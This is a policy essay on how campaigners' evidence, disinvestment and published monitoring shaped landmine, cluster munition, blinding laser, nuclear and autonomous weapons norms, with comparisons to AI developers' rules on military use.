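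### Campaigners as monitors

The landmine treaty signed in Ottawa in December 1997 has no permanent inspectors. Its members report on themselves each year, and non-members do not have to report. To fill this gap, the campaign has published *Landmine Monitor* every year since 1999 and later added a report on cluster munitions.

These reports are outsider evidence, but they come from campaigners with a declared aim. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) includes the campaign's demand that nobody use or make antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. The report has this bias, but it also criticises the treaty's own members. It lists 12 non-members that made antipersonnel mines or had not ruled out doing so. It also lists two members, Greece and Ukraine, that had missed their deadlines for destroying stocks by more than a decade, and describes growing signs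 that Ukraine was laying mines. When Thailand accused Cambodia of new mine use on their border, the report recorded the accusation and the denial without declaring either true.

Because the campaign monitors all states, researchers can compare the conduct of treaty members with that of states outside the treaty. A government also can't avoid appearing in the report by staying out of the treaty.

The casualty counts are minimums. The Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) lists 296 casualties in Nigeria in 2025, based on a database of conflict events, while Nigeria's government reported 577. If the government's figure is right, the database included only about half of the casualties. A country's count can therefore double because a ministry starts keeping records.

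### What the latest figures measure

The 2026 edition counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other explosives left over from war. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), that was 10% more than in 2024. It was also about twice the 2013 level, when the annual toll was the lowest since the campaign began counting.

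Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the high total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New mines certainly contributed, but they explain little of the latest increase, of 650 from the previous edition's 6,279 casualties. Syria's count alone rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602, and Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes one of the Monitor's authors attributing this to people returning home after the war. In Myanmar, where soldiers and rebels are still laying mines, the count fell from 2,029 to 1,891, though it remained the highest in the world.

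Casualty figures are a poor guide to whether governments are following the norm, because people still step on mines that soldiers laid years ago. Use and production show more directly what governments are doing now.

| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty members | 162 | 112 |
| Recorded casualties, 2025 | 6,929, including other explosive remnants | 1,063 |
| Members reported to have used them in the latest period | Ukraine | None confirmed |
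| Non-members reported to have used them | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Non-members that make them or keep the option | 15 | 18 |
| Signs of current production or development | India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia, South Korea | China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia, South Korea |
| Withdrawals so far | 5 | 1 |

The figures on cluster munitions, weapons that open in the air and scatter smaller bombs, come from Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* reports that the casualty toll was the third-highest since campaigners began counting in 2010. But nobody has confirmed any use by a member of the treaty banning these weapons since governments adopted it in May 2008.

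This record is less impressive than it looks, because a government that expects to need cluster munitions is unlikely to join the treaty banning them. Ukraine is a useful comparison because it has used both mines and cluster munitions in the same war but belongs only to the mine treaty.

### American policy since 1992

In October 1992, a year after the Cambodia report and five years before the mine treaty, which the United States did not join, Congress stopped US exports of antipersonnel mines for twelve months. Senator Patrick Leahy sponsored the measure, and in 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend it. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore and South Korea announced their own limits in the 1990s, and legal trade in the mines almost disappeared.

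The export halt cost the United States little. Congress noted in the 1992 law that the State Department had licensed only about $1 million of commercial mine exports in the previous ten years. The United States was less willing to give up using mines. At the treaty talks in Oslo in September 1997, American negotiators sought an exception for Korea and another for antipersonnel mines that protect antivehicle mines. The other governments refused, and Clinton declined to sign.

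Since then, American policy has changed with almost every president.

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton aims to join the treaty by 2006 if the military can find alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush drops that aim but promises to stop using long-lasting mines after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama ends production and limits use to the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump allows use anywhere of mines that destroy themselves |
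| 2022 | Biden restores the limit to Korea |
| 2024 | Biden sends antipersonnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump ends the limit to Korea again |

The 2014 US policy on landmines came closest to the treaty. Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes a pledge not to produce, acquire or replace the mines. Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* explains that in 2020 Trump passed the decision to use them to military commanders in the field. Biden reversed this, but in practice his reversal lasted only two years before the US shipped mines to Ukraine, seemingly ending a 32-year halt on exports.

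The current US rules come from a memo of 2 December 2025 by Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2025). Hegseth described mines as a "force multiplier" and removed all geographic limits on them. Commanders may authorise their use in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and the military may destroy old stock only if it is unsafe or doesn't work. Hegseth also ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and interim rules were to apply until he signed one.

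But Hegseth kept one restriction, the ban on American forces using *persistent* mines, which lack a mechanism to destroy themselves and a backup that disables them. Every activated mine must self-destruct within 30 days. This commitment dates from Bush's 2004 policy and has remained in place through Trump's two reversals. It addresses much of the harm that the surgeons and the Cambodia researchers documented, in which mines maimed civilians long after the soldiers had left. It was also relatively easy to accept for an army that already owned self-destructing mines.

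US use of antipersonnel mines has changed less than US policy on them. Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* notes that the US military has not widely used the mines since the Gulf War of 1991. The permissive policy of 2020 led to no known use. A norm against mines could explain this restraint, but so could their limited usefulness. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told the newspaper that the United States faces no threat against which mines are on balance useful.

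The war with Iran may have broken the pattern. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the new Monitor on visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The White House refused to comment. The evidence concerns antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, so the Monitor's editors list the United States only as a possible user of antipersonnel mines.

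The record on cluster munitions is similar. According to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), American forces have not used them in their own operations since 2009, although the United States never joined the treaty. It did supply them to Ukraine from 2023, and in early 2026 journalists reported that the Pentagon had agreed to buy at least $210 million of new cluster shells. The government would have had no reason to buy more if it had simply lost interest in the weapon, so the weapon's reputation probably contributed to the long pause. The purchase suggests that this reputation now deters the Pentagon less.

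### Naming the makers of mine parts

Campaigners also pressed American companies, which could not sign a treaty themselves, to follow the norm. For *Exposing the Source* (1997), Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had helped to make antipersonnel mines, their components or the systems that deliver them. Many supplied ordinary parts such as chips or plastic casings. The researchers wrote to the companies to ask them to give up the work.

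Seventeen of the 47 companies agreed. Motorola, whose components had been found in mines, was among the first. Alliant Techsystems, one of the main contractors, refused. It objected to the suggestion that it had contributed to the world's landmine problem, arguing that its mines self-destructed.

A response of 36% is high for a letter from a charity, and it fits the rule about costs. An electronics company with thousands of customers earned almost nothing from mine parts, so it had reason to avoid even slight embarrassment, while Alliant had much more to lose. Each company also received its own letter, so it couldn't leave the complaint for others to answer.

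But the companies have given up very little by making these promises. The United States stopped making antipersonnel mines at about the time the report came out, so no company has since had to turn down a large order. Hegseth's memo again allows the military to acquire the mines. If the Pentagon places orders, the companies will have to choose for the first time between large contracts and their 1997 promises, unless mergers and new managers have already made those promises irrelevant.

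### Banks, pension funds and Textron

Campaigners against cluster munitions added pressure through *disinvestment*, in which banks or funds withdraw money from a company because of what it makes or does. Norway's state pension fund sold its shares in several producers in 2005, three years before the treaty, and Belgium banned investment in such companies in 2007. From 2009 the Dutch peace group PAX regularly published lists of producers and the institutions that financed them. The 2016 edition of *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions* listed 158 institutions with $28 billion invested in seven producers.

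That total overstates how much money went into the weapons, because it covers investment in whole companies. The fact that investors fund whole companies also helps explain how disinvestment can work. When a fund sells its shares, somebody else buys them, usually at almost the same price, so the sale has little effect on the company. But any rise in the cost of capital applies to the whole company, while the profit comes from one product. Suppose a firm with $10 billion of capital earns $8 million a year from cluster munitions. If exclusion by some investors raises its cost of capital by a tenth of a percentage point, it loses $10 million a year and would do better to drop the product, an option not open to a company that makes nothing else.

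Textron, an American manufacturer, looked like a company in that position. It was better known for Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, but it also made the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small warheads, each with a sensor for finding a vehicle. Norway's fund excluded Textron in January 2009. On 30 August 2016, Textron told investors that it would stop making the weapon.

Campaigners attributed Textron's decision to stop making cluster munitions to *stigmatisation*, in which a weapon becomes so discredited that it damages the reputation of anyone who uses or makes it. Textron gave a narrower explanation. It depended on foreign buyers, and the political environment had made it hard to get the approval each sale needed from the president's administration and Congress. Orders had also fallen, and the Pentagon had not budgeted for new cluster munitions since 2007.

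The explanations overlap, because outsiders had helped close the export market. A 2009 US law barred the export of cluster munitions unless at least 99% of the small bombs exploded as intended, a standard the CBU-105 was said to meet. From 2015, Human Rights Watch documented Saudi-led forces using the weapon in Yemen and found warheads that had failed to explode. In May 2016, the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. That June, the House rejected a proposal to ban such transfers by law, 216 votes to 204. Textron announced its decision ten weeks after the vote.

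Most likely, outside evidence influenced the government, and the government's decision then led Textron to change course. Disinvestment may have made Textron's decision easier, but the company had been on Norway's list for more than seven years without doing so.

Pressure on investors doesn't work on state-owned manufacturers, which have no shares for a pension fund to sell. *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (Carey, 2026) reports new production in Israel under an American contract, although Israel had said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. The supplier in the Pentagon's $210 million purchase is owned by the Israeli government. South Korea's Hanwha avoided the pressure differently in 2020, by moving its cluster munitions business into a separate company. Investors who objected to cluster munitions could then buy Hanwha's shares, while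 production continued under another name.

### Did states give up only what they hardly needed?

Sceptics have long argued that these bans succeeded because mines and cluster munitions didn't matter very much. They say that governments gave up weapons of little use to them, countries that needed the weapons stayed out, and campaigners took the credit. The American export halt supports this view because the United States gave up little by it. So does the short list of countries that still use mines, since nearly all of them are at war or have a hostile border.

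Richard Price gave the main reply to the sceptics in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Armies had treated mines as an ordinary and necessary weapon for decades, and they didn't suddenly discover in the mid-1990s that mines were useless. Campaigners forced them to justify mines for the first time. Many officers then found their case weaker than they had assumed, and politicians sometimes overruled those who still objected. On Price's account, the campaign was partly responsible for the low value placed on mines. This explains the timing persuasively, which the sceptics struggle to do, but it also implies that governments can raise their estimate again.

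Adam Bower extended the argument to states outside the treaty in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). He argued that a treaty can change what counts as acceptable even when the strongest states refuse to join, and that those states then adjust their conduct and their excuses. American policy up to 2014 fits his account well, and so does Russia's defence of cluster munitions. According to Reuters, Russia maintains that the weapons are lawful and blames humanitarian problems on improper use, an argument that nobody would bother to make about ordinary artillery. But excuses are easy to make, and Russia has kept using the weapons.

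The sceptics' best evidence came in 2025, when five European governments began withdrawing from the mine treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania notified the United Nations on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five cited security, and each withdrawal took effect six months after notification. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March. At least 22 member states and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern about the departures from the mine treaty, and some 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, but none of the five governments reversed its decision.

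Poland, a former member of the Mine Ban Treaty, plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from Polish manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. That is more than a quarter of the roughly 55 million mines that treaty members have destroyed since the treaty began. Finland intends to start producing a million mines in 2028.

Finland is also a counterexample to the simplest version of the objection, that states give up only weapons they consider worthless. It joined the treaty only in 2012, after its armed forces had insisted for years that they needed mines along the 1,300-kilometre border with Russia. It then destroyed about a million mines, roughly as many as it now plans to make. The government overrode military advice and now plans to pay for replacements, which shows that it gave up something useful at a time when the danger seemed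 remote.

The objection is weakened further by Norway, which also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so fear of Russia cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north. Ukraine's case is harder for defenders of the norm. Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty in July 2025, which the treaty does not allow, and has since produced and used mines while still a member.

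The evidence supports a position between Price and the sceptics. Outside pressure can persuade governments to give up a weapon of moderate value, and most have kept to that decision, with 157 of the 162 current members reporting that they hold no stockpile. But the commitment has not reliably held when the weapon suddenly seemed much more valuable. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the invasion of a neighbouring country is a rival's sudden lead. A developer that adds a safeguard while it has little effect on business may remove it once it starts to drive customers away, whether or not the developer has signed a commitment.

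### The weapons that stayed legal

Some critics think such campaigns do harm even when they succeed. Neil Cooper's *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization* (2011) argues that condemning a few "pariah" weapons makes the rest of the arsenal look respectable. J. Marshall Beier's *Dangerous Terrain* (2011) argues that campaigners who condemned mines because they kill soldiers and children alike helped to present precision-guided bombs as the humane alternative, even though those bombs also kill civilians.

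The cluster munitions treaty exempts a weapon that carries fewer than ten small bombs, provided that each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, can find a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Several European armies could therefore keep artillery shells that met these conditions. Textron's bomb had similar sensors but carried 40 warheads, so it was not exempt.

American officials have used the same distinction to defend mines. In his 2025 memo, Hegseth argued that mines that reliably destroy themselves adequately reduce the risk to civilians. When Trump first loosened the rules, The Washington Times (2020) reported the Pentagon's claim that only 6 in a million would still be active after the set period. Explosives experts have long warned of much higher failure rates. A 1% rate would leave 10,000 in a million active.

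Cooper and Beier are right that armies now borrow the campaigners' language, but that doesn't prove the campaigns made war more destructive. That would be true only if governments used more of the permitted weapons than they would have without the bans, and nobody can observe what they would have done. Where it could, the landmine campaign also resisted the argument for permitting some weapons. It rejected any exemption for self-destructing mines, which was one reason the United States stayed out of the treaty. The criticism is stronger for cluster munitions, because governments wrote an exemption into that treaty.

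### How the cases fare on the four tests

The American export halt, the component makers' promises and Textron's exit all involve a country or companies outside the treaties, so the four tests of influence can be applied to them.

| Case | Came after the evidence? | Named actors changed more? | Fits the documented harm? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export halt, 1992 | Yes, by a year | Unclear, since other exporters followed | Partly, since it left American use alone | 32 years |
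| Mine component makers, 1996–97 | Yes, after letters to each company | Unknown, since nobody tracked a comparison group | Yes | Probably, but without a large order to test it |
| Textron, 2016 | Yes | Only in part, since other named producers continued | Yes, the company ended the product | At Textron, but the Pentagon now buys elsewhere |

The comparison column is the weakest, because outsiders named nearly everyone they could find, which left no control group. Antivehicle mines are a rough substitute for one. The same armies owned them, but campaigners put much less pressure on governments over them, and the treaty did not ban them. Governments then destroyed tens of millions of antipersonnel mines and mostly kept their antivehicle mines, as we would expect if the campaign mattered. However, antivehicle mines are also more useful against an invading army, which could also explain the result.

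Of the three, the export halt is the best evidence of outside influence on a non-signatory. It came soon after the Cambodia fieldwork, other exporters copied it, and it outlasted several changes of president. It also required the smallest sacrifice relative to the actor's size. Textron's decision required a larger one, but the evidence reached the company mainly through officials who controlled its export licences. Most AI developers need no such licence to sell to their customers, so outsiders have to take their evidence to someone else with comparable power over developers.

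## Nuclear, blinding and autonomous weapons: evidence gathered before the harm

Landmine campaigners could point to thousands of amputees, but people who oppose a weapon that armies have hardly used need other evidence, such as medical knowledge of what it would do to a body, computer models of what it would do to a city or a harvest, and records of near misses. They can make their case before anyone has built factories or trained troops around the weapon, when it is easiest to give up. But governments can more easily dismiss them as alarmists. Much research on frontier AI faces the same difficulty because it concerns harm that has not yet happened.

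### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A stronger beam can destroy a tank's optical sensors and the eyes of its crew. According to Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), diplomats first discussed laser weapons in the 1970s but made no progress, partly because lasers seemed futuristic compared with napalm, which had already burned people.

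Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986 to have blinding laser weapons banned. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on the weapons' technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects. The experts didn't need evidence from war victims, because doctors already knew the injury from laboratory accidents and eye surgery. The eye focuses a laser beam on the retina, making it roughly 100,000 times as intense, so a beam too weak to burn skin can still destroy sight. A damaged retina doesn't grow back, and surgeons can't replace it.

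Defenders of the weapon argued that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. The ICRC replied that many soldiers recover from bullet wounds, whereas those blinded by the weapon would be blind for life, and no prosthesis could help them. Most people can imagine going blind, and many dread it. Because the victims would have been soldiers, officers who supported a ban were protecting their own troops.

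The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons*, which identified at least ten American laser systems that could damage eyes. The one closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier could mount on a rifle. In September the defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle system. Governments adopted the ban that month, as a protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

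The United States followed the rule for more than thirteen years before it joined the protocol in 2009. This is arguably a better example of outside influence than the halt to American mine exports, because the change came soon after the evidence, ended a named product and has lasted. China offered a similar weapon, the ZM-87, for sale in 1995 and reportedly stopped making it around 2000.

The ban is narrow, however. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which the protocol defines as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes with no prospect of recovery. It exempts blindness that results incidentally from a lawful use, such as an attack on a tank's sensors. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding by any means, but according to Rosert and Sauer, the United States got its narrower wording in a closed meeting. Armies therefore kept their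 lasers for measuring range, guiding bombs and attacking sensors, and American troops in Iraq later used lasers that temporarily dazzle people.

The Pentagon gave up little more than one rifle attachment, but the army had paid to develop it and was about to buy it. The ban's narrow wording made it easy to accept, and the medical evidence gave governments a reason to accept it.

### Nuclear weapons

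Nuclear weapons had already harmed people in Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the places where governments tested them, and from 2013 survivors spoke at conferences on the weapons' humanitarian effects. But nobody had seen a nuclear war fought with modern arsenals, so the organisers also relied on models.

The first conference, in Oslo in March 2013, drew 127 governments. The second, in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, drew 146, and the third, in Vienna that December, drew 158. The British group Article 36 had modelled a single 100-kiloton warhead exploding over Manchester. It estimated that the explosion would kill 81,000 people and injure 212,000, far more than the region's hospitals could treat. For the Vienna conference, researchers at Chatham House, a London institute, drew on their study of 13 occasions since 1962 when a state came close to using a nuclear weapon by mistake or through miscalculation.

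The most ambitious model concerned the famine that could follow if India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. The fires would send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that normally washes it away. Less sunlight would reach the ground, temperatures would drop by more than 1°C and growing seasons would shorten. The physician Ira Helfand combined these results with crop models in *Nuclear Famine* (2013) and concluded that two billion people could be at risk of starvation.

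Each step in the famine model depends on the one before it, and the first is the most disputed. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, modelled the fires in more detail and found that far less soot would rise high enough to matter. The original researchers replied that the team had assumed too little material to burn. The Manchester estimate rests mostly on known effects of blast and heat, so it needs fewer assumptions, but it predicts a smaller catastrophe. Predictions of worse disasters generally need more assumptions, which gives opponents more to attack.

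The evidence had its clearest effect on states without nuclear weapons. Rosert and Sauer credit the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) with bringing the scientific evidence back to attention and building a coalition of charities, academics, former statesmen and non-nuclear governments. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning the weapons entirely. It took effect in January 2021 and now has more than seventy members.

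None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party" to the treaty. Almost all of NATO also stayed away from the talks, including Norway, which had hosted the first conference.

Nuclear restraint has since weakened. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had 270 warheads in early 2017 and 600 in early 2025. In March 2021, two months after the treaty took effect, Britain raised its stockpile ceiling to 260 warheads, having earlier planned a cut to 180. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026. The world total has continued to fall, but mainly because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired years ago, so campaigners can't claim the decline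 as a success.

The treaty may have had some effect on what nuclear-armed governments say. Its members condemned all nuclear threats in June 2022, after Russia had made several against the West over Ukraine. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, China and the United States, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The war itself is a more obvious cause of that wording than the treaty.

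Some investors also changed course. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. It cited changing attitudes at home and abroad, and campaigners credited the new treaty. But Norway's state fund had excluded several of the same companies in 2006, long before the conferences, so the treaty can't explain every such decision. Disinvestment hasn't stopped production either. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that its next land-based missile, built by Northrop Grumman, would cost about $141 billion. No pension fund can impose a loss on that scale, so disinvestment barely changes the sum in the rule about costs for a company with such a customer. The customer is also a state that rejects the norm.

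### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets and attacks them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has sought a treaty against such weapons since 2013. It hoped to act as early as the opponents of blinding lasers had, and to use many of the landmine campaign's methods. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, but only 30 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons supported a ban.

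Rosert and Sauer argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons copied its predecessors too closely. Anyone can recognise a landmine, and it causes a characteristic wound. Autonomy is harder to stigmatise because nobody can photograph it. It is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. A drone that a pilot steers one day may choose its own target the next, and neither the drone nor the wound will look any different.

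Rosert and Sauer also think the campaign chose a weak main argument, that autonomous weapons, like mines, cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Engineers can answer that by building better machines, and supporters already claim the weapons will be more precise than human soldiers. Rosert and Sauer would rather argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They recommend a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon. They would also press the convention's members to vote by majority, because its custom of consensus lets any one country block an agreement.

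The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey warned in 2019 against relying on dignity alone, because people disagree about what it means. It isn't obvious that someone dies with more dignity when a distant pilot fires the missile than when a machine does. But the choice of argument also determines what outsiders must prove. To show that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate, they would have to compare the errors of machines with those of soldiers over many attacks, and only armies have those figures. They need evidence from only one attack to show that a machine decided to kill.

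Campaigners have taken some of this advice. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that by 2019 Stop Killer Robots already included human control in its proposals. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC now wants states to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The advice on majority voting has had less effect, and the convention still works by consensus.

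In *From Landmines to Algorithms*, Kamnerdrat (2026), a master's student at Peking University, argues that the campaign has a credibility problem because the harm is "entirely anticipatory", and that it has weaker partners among governments than the landmine campaign had. In the 1990s, public pressure moved France and Britain away from the American position on mines. This time, it has not moved any major military power in a similar way. The paper appeared on the Thai foreign ministry's website, but Kamnerdrat does not speak for the ministry.

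Kamnerdrat's third complaint is that the campaign was divided. Scientists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted to warn about arms races and instability, but the campaign's leaders pressed them to focus on civilians and the laws of war. The paper takes this account from a 2020 study by Matthew Bolton and Cayman Mitchell. The quarrel was probably real, but it doesn't explain well why there is no treaty. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, so the campaign's message had evidently reached most governments. The opposition came from a few countries that want the weapons.

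### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

By the summer of 2026, some of the anticipated harm had occurred. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, one of them a 19-year-old student. The New York Times published an investigation in August, and Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises the evidence. Operators had launched about half a dozen drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones transmitted no radio signals, and they had cameras but no antennas through which a pilot could have steered them. The software had probably chosen the station's propane tanks as its target, but the drone struck an apartment building.

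Investigators found a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, inside two of the drones. Its contents were not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting.

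The evidence has weaknesses. It comes largely from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who are on one side of the war. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the computers came from the wreckage of other Russian drones, so the finding about this one would be an inference from similar aircraft. Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit* notes that the Guardian reported only one death. And when an autonomous drone misses its target, a human pilot might have missed it too.

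The evidence in an earlier case was even weaker. In 2021 UN investigators reported that Turkish-made drones capable of autonomous attack had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but they did not establish that the drones had chosen any targets themselves or killed anyone. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could establish more because they could read the code. Russia could prevent that in future by encrypting it.

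The distinction matters because both armies now routinely use a more limited form of autonomy. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds in case jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, and it maintains that a person decides whether to use the technology. If a treaty allowed this limited autonomy but banned what Russia apparently did, enforcing it would require evidence that investigators can usually get only from wreckage after the attack.

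The wreckage also led to a company, Nvidia, as mine fragments had once led to Motorola. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, a civilian module that sells from $249. It denied selling the modules in Russia and said it could not track each one through resellers. Motorola could stop selling parts to American mine makers, but a promise by Nvidia not to supply Russia would change little because Nvidia says it already doesn't sell there.

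### The review conference of November 2026

The New York Times published its findings twelve weeks before the convention's 128 members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, cited the attack when he called for an urgent ban, and said Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons too.

The members had already agreed in early September on a text that defined autonomous weapons and set out what limits should apply. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations. The drone attack is unlikely to explain the agreement, because the members had decided in 2023 that the expert group would report in 2026.

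The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel as another opponent of binding measures.

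Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year. Both have a point. The powers that build the weapons gave up nothing, but the expert group may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The previous review conference, in 2021, could not agree on any steps towards new law.

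The vote of 163 states is also a reason for caution about the one-third threshold that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed. Support for negotiations is far above that threshold, but under consensus the critical states decide the outcome, and here those states refuse.

### AI developers and military work

AI companies have written their own rules on military use, and have changed them more easily than states change treaties. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The campaign played a part, since members of the robot arms control committee organised a letter of support from academics, but the employees had the leverage because Google could not easily replace them.

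Several developers have since loosened their rules. The Future of Life Institute records some of these reversals in its index of AI companies.

| Date | Change | What the company gave as its reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cyber defence |
| November 2024 | Meta lets American defence agencies and contractors use its Llama models | Support for American security and technological leadership |
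| February 2025 | Google drops its 2018 promise on weapons | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |

Commercial judgement best explains OpenAI's policy change. The company was already working with the Pentagon's research agency, and it later won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept, a news site, revealed the new wording by comparing versions of the policy, but OpenAI did not restore the ban.

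Meta's decision came three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama for their own use. This outside evidence may have helped loosen Meta's rule, since Meta gained little by refusing the model to the US military if a rival's military already had it. But Meta had probably been planning the change for longer than three days, and it also wanted government customers.

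Google is the best test of employee pressure because it faced such pressure in both 2018 and 2026. In 2024 its managers showed they would resist, dismissing about fifty people over protests against a contract with Israel. In April 2026 hundreds of employees asked the chief executive to refuse classified military work. Within days, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The employees' objections were much the same as in 2018, but defence work was now worth more, rivals were taking it, and staff had less power to pressure the company by threatening to leave.

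Anthropic, by contrast, resisted when the Pentagon pressed AI companies early in 2026 to permit all lawful uses of their models. The company, already a Pentagon supplier, refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep it out of military contractors' work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the main measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

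Campaign evidence is a weak explanation for the refusal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, but accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. His objection would lapse once the models improved, whereas Stop Killer Robots wants permanent rules. He based his objection on what the company knew about its own product, and he raised it months before the attack in Zaporizhzhia. The campaign may have helped indirectly, since it had spent thirteen years making full autonomy a recognised limit.

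Commercial judgement explains only part of the refusal. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1.4% of the $14 billion a year that the company was then earning, so it could afford to lose the contract. The supply-chain label was far more dangerous, and the company told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions. Anthropic did gain customers and goodwill from the dispute, but it could hardly have counted on them. The managers' own convictions, and their wish to keep employees who shared them, fit the refusal better than expected profit does.

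OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break and claimed that it contained similar limits. Critics said the wording left room for domestic surveillance. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits, and many users deleted ChatGPT. OpenAI added explicit language on surveillance within days. Customers, employees and critics all pressed at once, so nobody can say which mattered most, but they had a published contract clause to argue over and another product to switch to.

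## Publishing test results for named products

Customers can leave a company for a safer rival only if they know which rival is safer. An outsider can tell them by testing competing products in the same way and publishing the results with the makers' names. The makers don't have to agree to this.

Suppose two carmakers each sell 100,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 a car, and a safer door frame would cost either of them $10 million. Buyers can't see the difference, so neither maker adds it. Then a tester starts publishing crash results. A maker whose car does worse than its rival's now loses a tenth of its sales to that rival, worth $20 million in profit. These are the changes in one maker's profit:

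| | Rival keeps the old frame | Rival adds the new frame |
|---|---|---|
| Maker keeps the old frame | $0 | −$20 million |
| Maker adds the new frame | +$10 million | −$10 million |

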